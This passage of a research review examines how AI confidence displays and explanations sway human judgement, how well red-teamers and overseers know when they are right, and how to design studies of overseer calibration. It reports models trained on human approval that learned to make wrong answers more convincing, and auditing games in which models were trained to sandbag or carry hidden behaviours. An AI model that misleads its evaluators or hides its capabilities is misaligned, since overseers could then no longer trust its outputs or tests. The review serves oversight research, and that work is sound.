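|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The discrimination gap was large for all three models. The models had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed little of it.

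The calibration errors depend partly on the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so they included more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a large sample of the trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment. Someone who sensibly expected 85% would have looked 22 points overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was about the same on the chosen questions (50%) as on the full set (51%).

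#### Changing only the style

In the second experiment, another 179 people each saw responses in nine styles. The models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and added a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one had 34. Each person saw all nine styles on different questions, and each question appeared about equally often in each style. This design has the same advantages as assigning people to groups, and it also cancels out differences in how people use the scale. But people who see both long and short explanations may treat length as a clue, and might ignore it if every explanation were long.

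People were more confident after short explanations than after none, and most confident after long ones. Long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test moderately favoured no real difference.

The models wrote a new explanation for each style, so the extra words were not pure padding. In one published example, a short "not sure" explanation of a correct physics answer ended by naming a different option as correct, which gave readers a good reason for doubt unrelated to length.

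The stated level of certainty also strongly affected people's confidence. The researchers had told the models which phrase to use, whether or not the answer was right, so the phrase was unrelated to accuracy. The experiment shows that wording can mislead people. It was still reasonable for participants to pay attention to the wording, because they had no way of knowing it had been assigned, and it makes sense to trust a source less when it says it is unsure.

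Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the judgements where it did. The area under the curve rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and calibration error fell for all three models. These figures are somewhat inflated because they chose the cutoffs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to get good results on the same data. But for GPT-3.5, the average across all the cutoffs they tried was still 0.65, compared with 0.59 for default explanations.

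Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their answers didn't become more accurate when the wording matched. Most participants knew too little to correct the model even when they rightly doubted it. An overseer who can pass doubtful answers to an expert would benefit more.

### Confidence shown as a percentage

An AI can also display its confidence as a number. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people judged whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but the researchers randomly assigned people to see an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%.

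After ten practice photos, participants said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (26%) recognised that it was overconfident. Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

The participants had almost no information about the AI's accuracy, so this isn't evidence that they were careless. They didn't learn which answers were right, and people working alone identified only about 65% of the photos correctly. Even with the right answers, ten photos would have been far too few to judge the AI's accuracy, because an AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

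Participants then judged 30 more photos, again without learning the answers. The "misuse rate", how often people switched to a wrong suggestion, was 28% with the calibrated AI and 41% with the overconfident one. These appear to be shares of the nine photos that the AI got wrong, which would mean about 2.5 bad switches per person with the calibrated AI and 3.7 with the overconfident one. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with the calibrated AI and by 7.2 points with the overconfident one.

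People in both groups switched to right suggestions about 27% of the time, which is odd because a display that simply made people trust the AI more should have increased these switches too. One possible reason is that the percentages on individual photos, which varied by up to 15 points around the average, were less useful for spotting wrong suggestions in the overconfident group.

An underconfident display did harm too. People switched to right suggestions only 17% of the time, and their accuracy rose by only 6.5 points.

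The experiment shows that displayed confidence changes what people accept. It doesn't show whether it also changes how confident they would say they are, because the researchers didn't ask people to rate their confidence in their final answers. Asking people whether they trusted the AI would have missed the effect, because after the practice photos the groups' ratings of trust in its predictions, its confidence and its overall ability did not differ significantly.

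#### Warning people about the AI

In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI correctly described it as overconfident. They had just read the answer, so this mostly tests whether they remembered and believed it.

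The misuse rate with the overconfident AI was 32%, down from 41% in the first experiment, but people also switched to right suggestions less often (20% instead of 27%). Accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not significantly different from the earlier gain of 7.2. The warning seems to have made people doubt good and bad suggestions alike. Its wording may have contributed, because its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The researchers also ran the two experiments separately, without randomly assigning people between them, which weakens the comparison.

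### Does the AI's confidence rub off on people?

People might also copy an AI's confidence when they judge their own work. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as age and occupation. Participants made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. The AI was right on 80% of its predictions, and the confidence it showed averaged 80.4%.

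Participants got 64% right on their own, and this hardly changed between stages. Their average confidence in their own predictions moved closer to the AI's confidence level of 80.4% when they worked with it, and was still closer afterwards than at the start. About three-quarters of participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level made their calibration worse.

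The experiment doesn't establish that participants copied the AI's confidence, because everyone saw the same level of AI confidence. Most participants were less confident than the AI, whose confidence was 80.4%, so anything that made people generally more confident, such as practice, would have brought them closer to that figure. Li and colleagues reply that some people who had been more confident than the AI became less confident, but regression to the mean would also produce this.

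The researchers randomly assigned some people to be told after each prediction whether they were right. Those people's confidence moved less towards the AI's level. This is good evidence that feedback helps, but it doesn't show that the others were copying the AI's confidence. People who keep learning that they are wrong a third of the time have a reason not to become more confident, with or without an AI.

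Li and colleagues also report that the correlation between people's confidence and accuracy fell from 0.17 in the first stage to 0.06 and 0.03 in the next two. With 270 people, differences this small could be due to chance. Participants also differed little in skill. Their accuracy over all 120 predictions had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and chance alone could produce about 4.4. Accuracy scores from a single stage of 40 predictions would be even noisier, so they were very unlikely to correlate strongly with confidence.

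When the AI acted as an adviser, people's average confidence in their final decisions was typically within 3 points of the AI's confidence, compared with 8 points for their first answers. This can be sensible, because someone who accepts a suggestion from a calibrated AI should usually be about as confident in it as the AI is. It becomes a problem when people carry that confidence over to work they do alone.

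A better test of copying would randomly assign people to AIs that show different levels of confidence, then ask those people how confident they are in their own answers. The photo experiment varied the AI's confidence but didn't record people's confidence in each answer, and the income experiment did the reverse.

### Training people's own confidence

Ma and colleagues tried to improve how people weigh an AI's confidence against their own, using the same kind of income prediction. They first tested whether displaying the AI's confidence was enough. Among 94 people, those who saw the AI's confidence were no more accurate and no better calibrated than those who saw only its suggestions. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more right ones.

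The researchers then compared three kinds of training in 241 people who worked without AI. Some had to explain why their prediction might be wrong, some bet virtual coins on their predictions, and some got feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. All three groups were more accurate than an untrained group, but only the explanations and the feedback reduced calibration error. The untrained group was the worst calibrated, yet rated its own confidence as more appropriate than the explanation and feedback groups rated theirs.

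In the last experiment, 57 people got the feedback training and 60 didn't. All of them then worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. The trained people had lower calibration error than the untrained people. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident. They also made fewer errors when the AI was right, and their final answers were more accurate.

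Training didn't significantly reduce how often people ended up wrong when the AI was wrong. It also didn't significantly improve their accuracy when they had initially disagreed with the AI. These initial disagreements are the best test of whether people weigh advice well, because a better first answer can reduce errors even if someone ignores the AI.

Much of the benefit may have come from better first answers. Trained people were already 78% accurate before they saw the AI's suggestions, and the suggestions didn't significantly raise their accuracy. In training, they had made many predictions and been shown the right answers, while the untrained group did only a few demonstration tasks, so the trained group may have learned more about predicting income. Higher accuracy could also have lowered their calibration error by itself, as in the debate experiments.

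Trained people made more errors than untrained people when the AI showed high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one. Going with the more confident side works well only if the AI's confidence is informative. The AI in this experiment was well calibrated, but the same habit would lead people to accept more bad advice from an overconfident AI.

### Training an AI to win approval

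Training a model on human approval can make its presentation misleading even if developers don't intend it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some models answered questions about long texts and argued for their answers. The researchers tried two training rewards for these models, one based on general user preferences and the other on people's verdicts on similar arguments. Other models wrote short programs and were rewarded for passing two simple tests, which were meant to imitate how people check code.

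Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know which version of the model they were judging and never saw the same question twice.

Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed how many were correct.

| Task | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
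|---|---|---|
| Text questions, general reward | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Text questions, task-specific reward | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programs | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The last column uses only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Each text question had two possible answers, so both versions had given the same wrong answer, and only the argument for it differed. The text results are therefore unusually clear evidence that presentation can mislead people. The programming results are harder to interpret because two wrong programs can contain different bugs, and the trained model's bugs may have been harder to find.

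Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers instead of human approval. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less, so the misleading effect seems to come from rewarding approval and not from reinforcement learning itself.

#### Were the raters more confident?

People rated their confidence that an output was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After training, more wrong text answers received a rating of 100%, and more wrong programs received 75%. But the researchers warn against treating these ratings as true probabilities, because the payments discouraged people from saying they were unsure.

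For programs, a correct verdict paid $9 if the person claimed to be certain and $4 at 75% confidence. A wrong verdict paid $1 and $2 respectively. Someone who believes their verdict has a 60% chance of being right therefore expects

0.6 × $9 + 0.4 × $1 = $5.80

for claiming certainty, but only $3.20 for choosing 75%. For text questions, the payment depended only on whether the verdict was right, so people had no financial reason to report their confidence carefully. The payments were the same before and after training, so they can't easily explain why people's confidence in wrong outputs rose. They do make the numbers useless for calculating calibration error.

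The result is also dated, because the models had only about 7 billion parameters and were far weaker than today's. The experiment shows that ordinary training methods can make wrong answers more convincing, but not how often this happens with current models.

#### Newer experiments

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a test in which each participant judges eight AI answers, four right and four wrong. One group sees only the answers. Each of the other groups also sees either the model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for each answer, or arguments for and against each answer. If a format increases acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount, it has increased participants' trust without improving their judgement.

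Presentation can also sway language models that act as judges. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), the model DeepSeek-R1 gave higher confidence ratings when it was shown more explanatory material. The fullest version multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 40 compared with the basic one. This result is not direct evidence about people, but it matters to a team that uses a model's confidence to decide which outputs a person should check.

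Presentation can also improve decisions. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) studied laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses with an AI's help. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in the AI was high and 8% when their trust was lower. The researchers then gave people reasons to doubt the AI's suggestion when their trust was high, and reasons to accept it when their trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. This method required people to report their trust after every problem, because the researchers couldn't accurately predict trust from behavior.

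## How can confidence be checked in red-teaming, where not all failures are known?

All the measures of calibration described so far need an answer key, and in red-teaming part of the key is missing. Reviewers can check, imperfectly, whether a single output is a real failure, but nobody can look up whether a system has any serious failures left. Nearly all the data are about single outputs.

### Do reviewers agree with red-teamers?

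In an early comparison, 324 crowdworkers made almost 39,000 attempts to get language models to say something harmful (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). They rated each of their own attempts from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful), and by these ratings about 35% succeeded. Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the attempts on the same scale.

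The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa among all four raters was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted a rating of 3 or 4 as a success and anything lower as a failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the red-teamer. Three of the six possible pairs of raters include the red-teamer, and kappa for those three must have averaged roughly 0.43 for the overall figure to be 0.49. Red-teamers therefore agreed with reviewers only a little less than reviewers agreed with each other.

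Kappa measures how much raters agree, not who rates higher, so these figures don't show whether red-teamers rated their attempts too highly. The ratings also measure how successful an attempt was, not how confident the red-teamer was in that judgment. For example, a red-teamer can be certain that an attempt was only slightly successful.

A public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference came closer to recording what participants believed. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that 2,244 people had 50 minutes each to attempt up to 21 challenges. They submitted a conversation for grading once they believed they had succeeded. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 6,384 submissions, of which 2,702 were accepted. That is 42%, although the slides give 45%.

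So most of the believed successes were rejected. If participants had been nearly certain each time, this would be strong evidence for claim A, that confidence misleads whoever relies on it. But if rejected submissions carried no penalty, it made sense to submit a conversation with only a 40% chance of acceptance. The three prize winners had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted (81%). The organisers picked the winners by the points that accepted submissions earned, so this high rate doesn't show that better red-teamers are better at knowing when they have succeeded.

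Red-teamers may also count too few failures. In a pilot by the US standards agency, NIST (2025), red-teamers reported how many of their attempts had worked, and annotators separately judged whether the application had broken its rules. NIST converted both to scores out of 10, where higher means more risk. For three example applications, the red-teamers' reports gave scores of 1.98, 3.13 and 1.89, while the annotators' labels gave 3.87, 5.40 and 4.24. The red-teamers may have overlooked failures they had caused, but the gap could also come from the conversion, because one score is based on a count of attempts and the other on labels of conversations.

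NIST's questionnaire asked red-teamers how often it was obvious that a violation had occurred. The answers were "most of the time", "sometimes" and "rarely", and anyone unsure had to choose "rarely". These answers are too coarse to measure calibration, and they don't show which verdicts the red-teamer doubted.

### When the answer key has mistakes in it

Newer studies have also found that reviewers often disagree. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) collected 8,360 red-teaming conversations and had two annotators judge each one, with a third arbitrating when their judgments were far apart. Agreement was about 0.5 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, kappa for whether a response was harmful averaged only 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72.

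Agreement isn't always this low. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.80 overall, though it was 0.53 for one of the four models. (Alpha tends to fall when nearly all outputs get the same rating, so raters weren't necessarily worse at judging that model.)

If we treat disagreement as noise in the answer key, we can see how it can make a calibrated person look overconfident. Suppose a red-teamer gives 200 verdicts with 95% confidence, and 190 are right. A reviewer checks them all but mislabels a random 10% of the outputs. The reviewer will agree with about 171 of the 190 right verdicts and, by mistake, with about one of the ten wrong ones. The red-teamer's measured accuracy is then 172 out of 200, or 86%, which makes them look 9 points overconfident.

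If *a* is the red-teamer's true accuracy and *e* is the reviewer's error rate, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a − e(2a − 1).

If 10% of the labels used to score verdicts are wrong, measured accuracy falls by 2 percentage points for verdicts that are right 60% of the time, 5 points for those right 75% of the time, and 9 points for those right 95% of the time. This makes red-teamers look more overconfident than they are, especially on the verdicts they are surest of, which a developer is most likely to act on without checking.

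A researcher who knows the error rate can correct for this. Here, (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 gives back 0.95. The rate of disagreement between reviewers roughly indicates the error rate, because two reviewers who independently err on 10% of outputs will disagree on 18% of them. In *DisaBench*, pairs of annotators agreed on 382 of 525 responses and disagreed on the other 27%. If all the disagreement came from independent errors, each annotator would be wrong about 16% of the time, and a calibrated red-teamer who was 95% sure would match a single annotator only 80% of the time.

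The correction fails when red-teamers and reviewers make the same mistakes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) notes that an annotator may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. If the red-teamer knows no more about the country, the two will agree and both be wrong. Suppose a red-teamer is 95% sure but right only 85% of the time, and the reviewer is wrong on 10% of outputs, all of which the red-teamer also got wrong. They will agree 95% of the time, and the red-teamer will look perfectly calibrated.

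#### Disagreement that isn't error

Calling disagreement "error" also assumes that there is a right answer. Weidinger and colleagues found that annotators from the group under attack saw a violation of the hate-speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators. Some annotators disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the rules. In *DisaBench*, annotators ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, but their typical severity ratings ranged from 2 to 4, so they seem to have used different thresholds.

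Weidinger and colleagues therefore keep all the ratings and the reasons behind them, and treat the disagreement as information. Calibration still makes sense in such cases if red-teamers instead estimate what share of reviewers would call an output a failure. Researchers can then compare this estimate with the share of a panel that does so.

#### Automated reviewers

Many red-teaming studies now use software to judge outputs. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated evaluators on the same 1,040 outputs, half from each of two models. The measured failure rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. All eight evaluators agreed on 928 outputs, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had labelled as failures.

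An evaluator can be accurate overall and still give a poor list of failures. The simplest evaluator, which only looked for refusal phrases, disagreed with the human labels on 34 of the 1,040 outputs (3%). Because failures were rare, this was enough to make its list unreliable. The human annotator counted only 41 of the 68 outputs it flagged (60%) as failures. The human labels come from one person, so they may be wrong too.

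Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula. If α is the true failure rate, then on average

measured rate = (share of failures caught) × α + (share of sound outputs wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured failure rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. A red team that correctly rated these systems as equally unsafe would appear to be wrong. Wan and colleagues had a similar problem. One evaluator rated the first model more than twice as vulnerable as the second (4.4% against 1.9%), another found the reverse (3.5% against 7.7%), and the rates based on human labels were close (4.2% and 5.0%).

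### What 300 clean probes show

Now suppose a red team finds no failures. If the team draws 300 inputs independently and at random from those the system will receive, and the system fails on a share *p* of such inputs, the chance that all 300 come back clean is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

A system with a 1% failure rate would get through 300 probes without a failure with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A system that failed more often would pass the test less than 5% of the time. If all 300 probes are clean, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of clean probes.

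The 95% is how often the method gives a correct bound, not the chance that the system has no failures. A system that fails on 0.5% of inputs has a 22% chance of passing the same test, and would still fail about 5,000 times in a million uses. The team would need about three million probes without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

The calculation also assumes that someone would notice every failure. One evaluator that Wan and colleagues tested missed 21 of the 48 labelled failures. If a team's reviewer missed the same share, 300 clean results would only put an upper bound of about 1.8% on the true failure rate.

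#### Probes that resemble each other

Red-teamers often try many versions of one idea. If the 300 probes are 30 variants of each of ten ideas, and all the variants of an idea pass or fail together, the team has made only ten independent tests, and the bound rises from 1% to 26%. Most real cases will be somewhere in between. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, and some produced many of theirs by filling in a single template.

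#### Probes that someone chose

Red-teamers choose inputs where they expect to find failures rather than drawing them at random, so the bound applies to inputs like the ones they chose. Ordinary users may encounter fewer failures, and a more skilled attacker may find more. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate means little until researchers specify the attackers' goals and resources and what counts as success.

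The number of attempts someone can make also matters. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing a failure, then 392 independent attempts have a 98% chance of causing at least one failure. A bound of 1% per attempt therefore gives little assurance when someone can keep trying.

#### Inputs that nobody tried

If the team never tests some kind of use, it can't learn how often the system fails there by testing other uses, however many probes it runs. Suppose 2% of a system's inputs are in a language the team didn't test, and half of those cause failures. The overall failure rate is then 1%, even if the team ran a million probes in English and found no failures.

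Ganguli and colleagues found gaps like this in their red-teaming data. The data included no attacks related to writing code, although the models were trained partly on code. Informal testing inside the company had also turned up successful types of attack that the crowdworkers never used.

Weidinger and colleagues took conversations from three red-teaming projects and real conversations that users had flagged for bad behaviour, and sorted them all by topic. About 30% of the flagged conversations (954 of 3,165) but less than 1% of the red-teaming conversations (88 of 11,626) fell into a group about advice and recommendations. The red-teamers had therefore done little testing in an area where users often reported problems, though many of those reports may have been about unhelpful answers rather than dangerous ones.

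#### Waiting to see what turns up

A developer can also compare a red team's past assurances with what people discovered later. Suppose a team said it was 90% sure that each of 20 systems had no serious failure left. If the team was calibrated, about two of the systems should turn out to have one. If six do, the team was very probably overconfident, because a calibrated team would see six or more only about 1% of the time (treating the systems as independent). But finding a failure in only one system isn't good evidence that the team was calibrated, because the others may have failures that nobody has found yet.

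### Hiding a flaw for teams to find

Researchers can plant a flaw themselves so that they know the correct answer, as studies of code review do with defects. In an "auditing game", one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another investigates it without knowing what the flaw is. No such study has yet measured well whether investigators' confidence tracks their accuracy.

In the best-known game, which Anthropic ran in 2025, three of four teams found the hidden flaw. With so few teams, the result is compatible with a chance of success anywhere from about 19% to 99%, assuming each team had the same chance. The count also doesn't show how confident each team was, or whether the team that failed knew it had failed.

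Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, published a team's probabilities alongside the correct answers. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is during tests. The team of three or four investigators received five models. Two had been trained to sandbag and three were harmless, though some of the harmless ones had odd habits designed to arouse suspicion. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier games had not used harmless models in this way to test for false alarms. The investigators had 160 person-hours for the first phase. In the second phase they had another 80 and could also train the models, but nobody told them between phases how they had done.

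| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

Taken at face value, these numbers are very poor. Their Brier scores, 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, are both worse than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by saying 50% every time.

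But the rules of the game distorted the team's probabilities. To win, the team had to give at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every harmless one. A team that was 70% sure a model was sandbagging could not win by saying 70%, so it was better off saying 90%. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated for this reason, and its answers are consistent with that. In the first phase, four of the five probabilities were between 91% and 95%, and in the second, two were 49%.

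The two overall figures of 49% also contradict the probabilities the investigators gave for each test. In the second phase, they thought there was a 60% chance that Maple was sandbagging at tic-tac-toe, and a 60% chance that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning problems. The chance that a model is sandbagging on at least one test can't be lower than the chance that it is sandbagging on a particular test, so the overall figures are better read as votes than as probabilities.

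The probabilities for single tests had no such thresholds, and they also suggest overconfidence. In the first phase, the investigators gave probabilities for 12 combinations of a harmless model and a test. The right answer was "no" for all 12, but for five of them the investigators put the probability of "yes" at 80% or more. They also wrote that they were confident that Cedar, which was sandbagging, was the only model anyone should deploy.

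In the case of Yew, prior expectations led to this kind of mistake. The investigators had a small model for comparison that they knew was harmless, and Yew was a copy of it, padded to look larger. They expected a larger model to do better, so they took Yew's ordinary mistakes as signs of deceit. They became 95% sure that Yew was sandbagging, and didn't lower that figure in the second phase, when they ran out of time to test it further.

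The investigators also misjudged which evidence to trust. A method that looked for signs of deception inside the models pointed correctly to Cedar in the first phase. But they had little confidence in it, partly because it gave false alarms on other models, and relied more on methods that misled them.

These results support claim A for this team, but they are little evidence about investigators in general. The team's errors were not independent, since one mistaken idea about what sandbagging looks like could have produced several of them. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and ten models, five of them from an easier practice game, are too few to estimate how reliable such investigations are.

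In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator, which made many more investigations possible. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best tool. As with the human team, good evidence did not guarantee success, because the agent sometimes failed to use what it found with its tools.

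The benchmark doesn't measure confidence, though. After each investigation, the agent lists ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them is right. The agent doesn't have to say which guess it believes or how strongly. Every model also has something to find, so an agent that suspects every model isn't penalized for false alarms.

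## Which study designs can show that overseers are miscalibrated?

No common study design can by itself test all three claims: that confidence misleads whoever relies on it (claim A), that overseers cannot tell which verdicts are wrong (claim B), and that weaker overseers have less insight than stronger ones (claim C). Claim A requires different evidence from claims B and C.

| Design | Claim A | Claim B | Claim C | What can still mislead |
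|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartile plot from one test | No | No | No | Luck in the scores, sensible guessing |
| Estimate of total score | For totals only | No | No | Totals can be right when single verdicts are not |
| Probability for each verdict | Yes | Yes | No | Noisy reports, unusual outputs |
| Separate test of skill | No | No | Only with confidence in each verdict | Discrimination rises with accuracy |
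| Comparing one person's verdicts | No | Yes | No | Some outputs are easier than others |
| Random assignment | Yes | Only with confidence in each verdict | No | Ends of the scale, dropouts |
| Seeded errors plus sound outputs | For errors of that kind | For errors of that kind | No | Planted errors may be unlike real ones |

Two study designs can lead to different conclusions about the same people. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 80 German students 300 questions about which of two West German cities was larger. The students' confidence in single answers averaged 70.8%, close to the 71.7% they got right. But when they estimated how many of the last 50 questions they had got right, their estimates were about nine too low, so a researcher who asked only for totals would have reported severe underconfidence.

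Comparing people can also give a different answer from comparing one person's good and bad work. When Dissanayake and colleagues tracked programmers' eye movements across all the tasks with silent defects, the programmers' eyes paused less often when they repaired the defect (147 times a minute) than when they missed it (167). But among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, their eyes paused about seven more times a minute on the defect they caught. The pooled figures mixed differences between people with differences between the same person's careful and careless checking.

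### Splitting the outputs in two

Splitting the outputs removes the false gap that appears when a researcher uses the same score to sort overseers and to measure their overconfidence. Suppose 100 overseers judge 40 outputs each, in random order. Their true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and each overseer knows their own accuracy and states it as their confidence. The researcher sorts them into quarters by their scores on the 20 odd-numbered outputs, then measures their overconfidence on the 20 even-numbered ones.

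As in the earlier 20-output example, the bottom quarter of overseers average about 54% on the odd-numbered outputs, but their true accuracy averages about 64%. Their bad luck on the odd-numbered outputs doesn't carry over to the even-numbered ones, so they average about 64% there.

| Quarter, by odd-numbered score | Confidence | Odd-numbered score | Even-numbered score | Gap on odd | Gap on even |
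|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 64% | 54% | 64% | +10 | 0 |
| Top | 76% | 86% | 76% | −10 | 0 |

The researcher can then swap the two halves and average the results. *Overconfidence* (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999) applied the same idea to topics instead of people. It used one set of questions to measure how hard each topic was and another to measure how overconfident people were. According to Juslin and colleagues, the hard–easy effect was then no longer significant across the eight topics.

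Splitting each overseer's outputs in half makes the estimate less precise, because only one half is used to measure the gap. With 25 people in the bottom quarter and 20 even-numbered outputs each, the gap of zero has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. If each overseer had judged only 20 outputs in total, each half would have ten, and the margin would be about 6 points.

Splitting the outputs also works only if an overseer's luck on one half is unrelated to their luck on the other. If output 2 is a lightly edited copy of output 1, output 4 a copy of output 3, and so on, anyone who misjudges one output in a pair will probably misjudge the other. In the extreme case, every overseer gets the same score on both halves and the full 10-point gap returns. Outputs that share a bug, a source document or a misleading explanation should therefore go in the same half.

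Splitting also can't remove the effects of overseers' uncertainty about their own accuracy. If none of these overseers knew how accurate they were and they all said 70%, the bottom quarter would still look 6 points overconfident, even though they would have no less insight into their accuracy than the others.

#### Adding confidence in each answer

To test claim C, researchers need a separate measure of skill and enough confidence ratings to measure discrimination. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) collected both in a preregistered study, *Skill and self-knowledge*. They gave 151 students and graduates puzzles that involved choosing which of two pieces completed a pattern. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. On another 90, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The researchers chose puzzles of similar difficulty to avoid inflating the measure of insight.

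Weaker performers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well, but only by about as much as their lower accuracy would predict. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′, which adjusts for accuracy, was unrelated to performance. Weaker performers were also less confident on average, but they still overestimated themselves the most, which the researchers attributed overwhelmingly to their low scores.

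This is the most direct evidence against claim C so far, though it can't rule out a small difference. With 151 people, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about 0.16 either way, and noise in each person's ratio would make any real correlation look smaller. For a team lead, a weak overseer's confidence is still a poorer guide to where the errors are, even if weakness at the task fully explains why.

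### Comparing a study with simulated overseers

A researcher who isn't sure which artefacts affect a study can simulate the study with overseers who have perfect insight. If the simulation gives the same result as the real study, that result is not evidence that the real overseers lack insight.

Suppose 100 overseers judged 20 outputs each and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Their scores averaged 70%, with a standard deviation of 12.9 points.

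1. Estimate how much true accuracy varies. The variance of the scores is 0.0166, and chance accounts for 0.0102 of it. The remaining 0.0064 is a standard deviation of 8 points.
2. Create 100 overseers whose true accuracies have that average and spread, and who know their own accuracy exactly.
3. Give each of them 20 verdicts, each of which is right with that probability.
4. Turn private confidence into reports by adding random error. Record anything below 50% as 50% and anything above 100% as 100%, and round the answers if the real scale had only a few options.
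5. Sort the simulated overseers into quarters and calculate their overconfidence exactly as in the real study, including any exclusions. Then repeat everything a few thousand times.

If the reporting error has a standard deviation of 14 points, the bottom quarter will look about 12 points overconfident, and 95% of the simulated studies will give a figure between roughly 8 and 15. So if a real study found 14 points of overconfidence in that quarter, overseers with perfect self-knowledge could have produced the result.

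It also helps to simulate the opposite case, in which nobody knows their own accuracy and everyone privately feels 70% sure. The bottom quarter then looks about 17 points overconfident, with a range of roughly 13 to 21. A result of 14 points fits both populations, so the bottom quarter's overconfidence distinguishes them poorly. The difference in confidence between the top and bottom quarters distinguishes them much better. It averages about 10 points if people know their own accuracy and zero if they don't, and the two ranges don't overlap. Running the simulation before recruiting anyone would have shown this.

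These simulated overseers differ only in whether they know their general accuracy. To test claim B, the researcher has to give each verdict its own chance of being right and let only one population know those chances. Testing claim C requires a population in which this knowledge increases with skill.

#### Where the noise estimate comes from

The result depends on how much reporting error goes into the simulation. Juslin and colleagues got their figure of 14 points by assuming that people's private judgements were calibrated. That assumption is fair for finding out how error at the ends of the scale can affect results. But a study of whether overseers are calibrated can't estimate reporting error this way, because the estimate will include real miscalibration.

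Repeated ratings give a better estimate of the noise in overseers' confidence ratings. If the same overseers rate some of the same outputs again a few days later, and the differences between their two ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the random error in a single rating has a standard deviation of about 20/√2 ≈ 14 points. People may remember their first answer, which would make the noise look too small, so the repeats should be a few unmemorable outputs mixed in with new ones.

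### When a correction makes things worse

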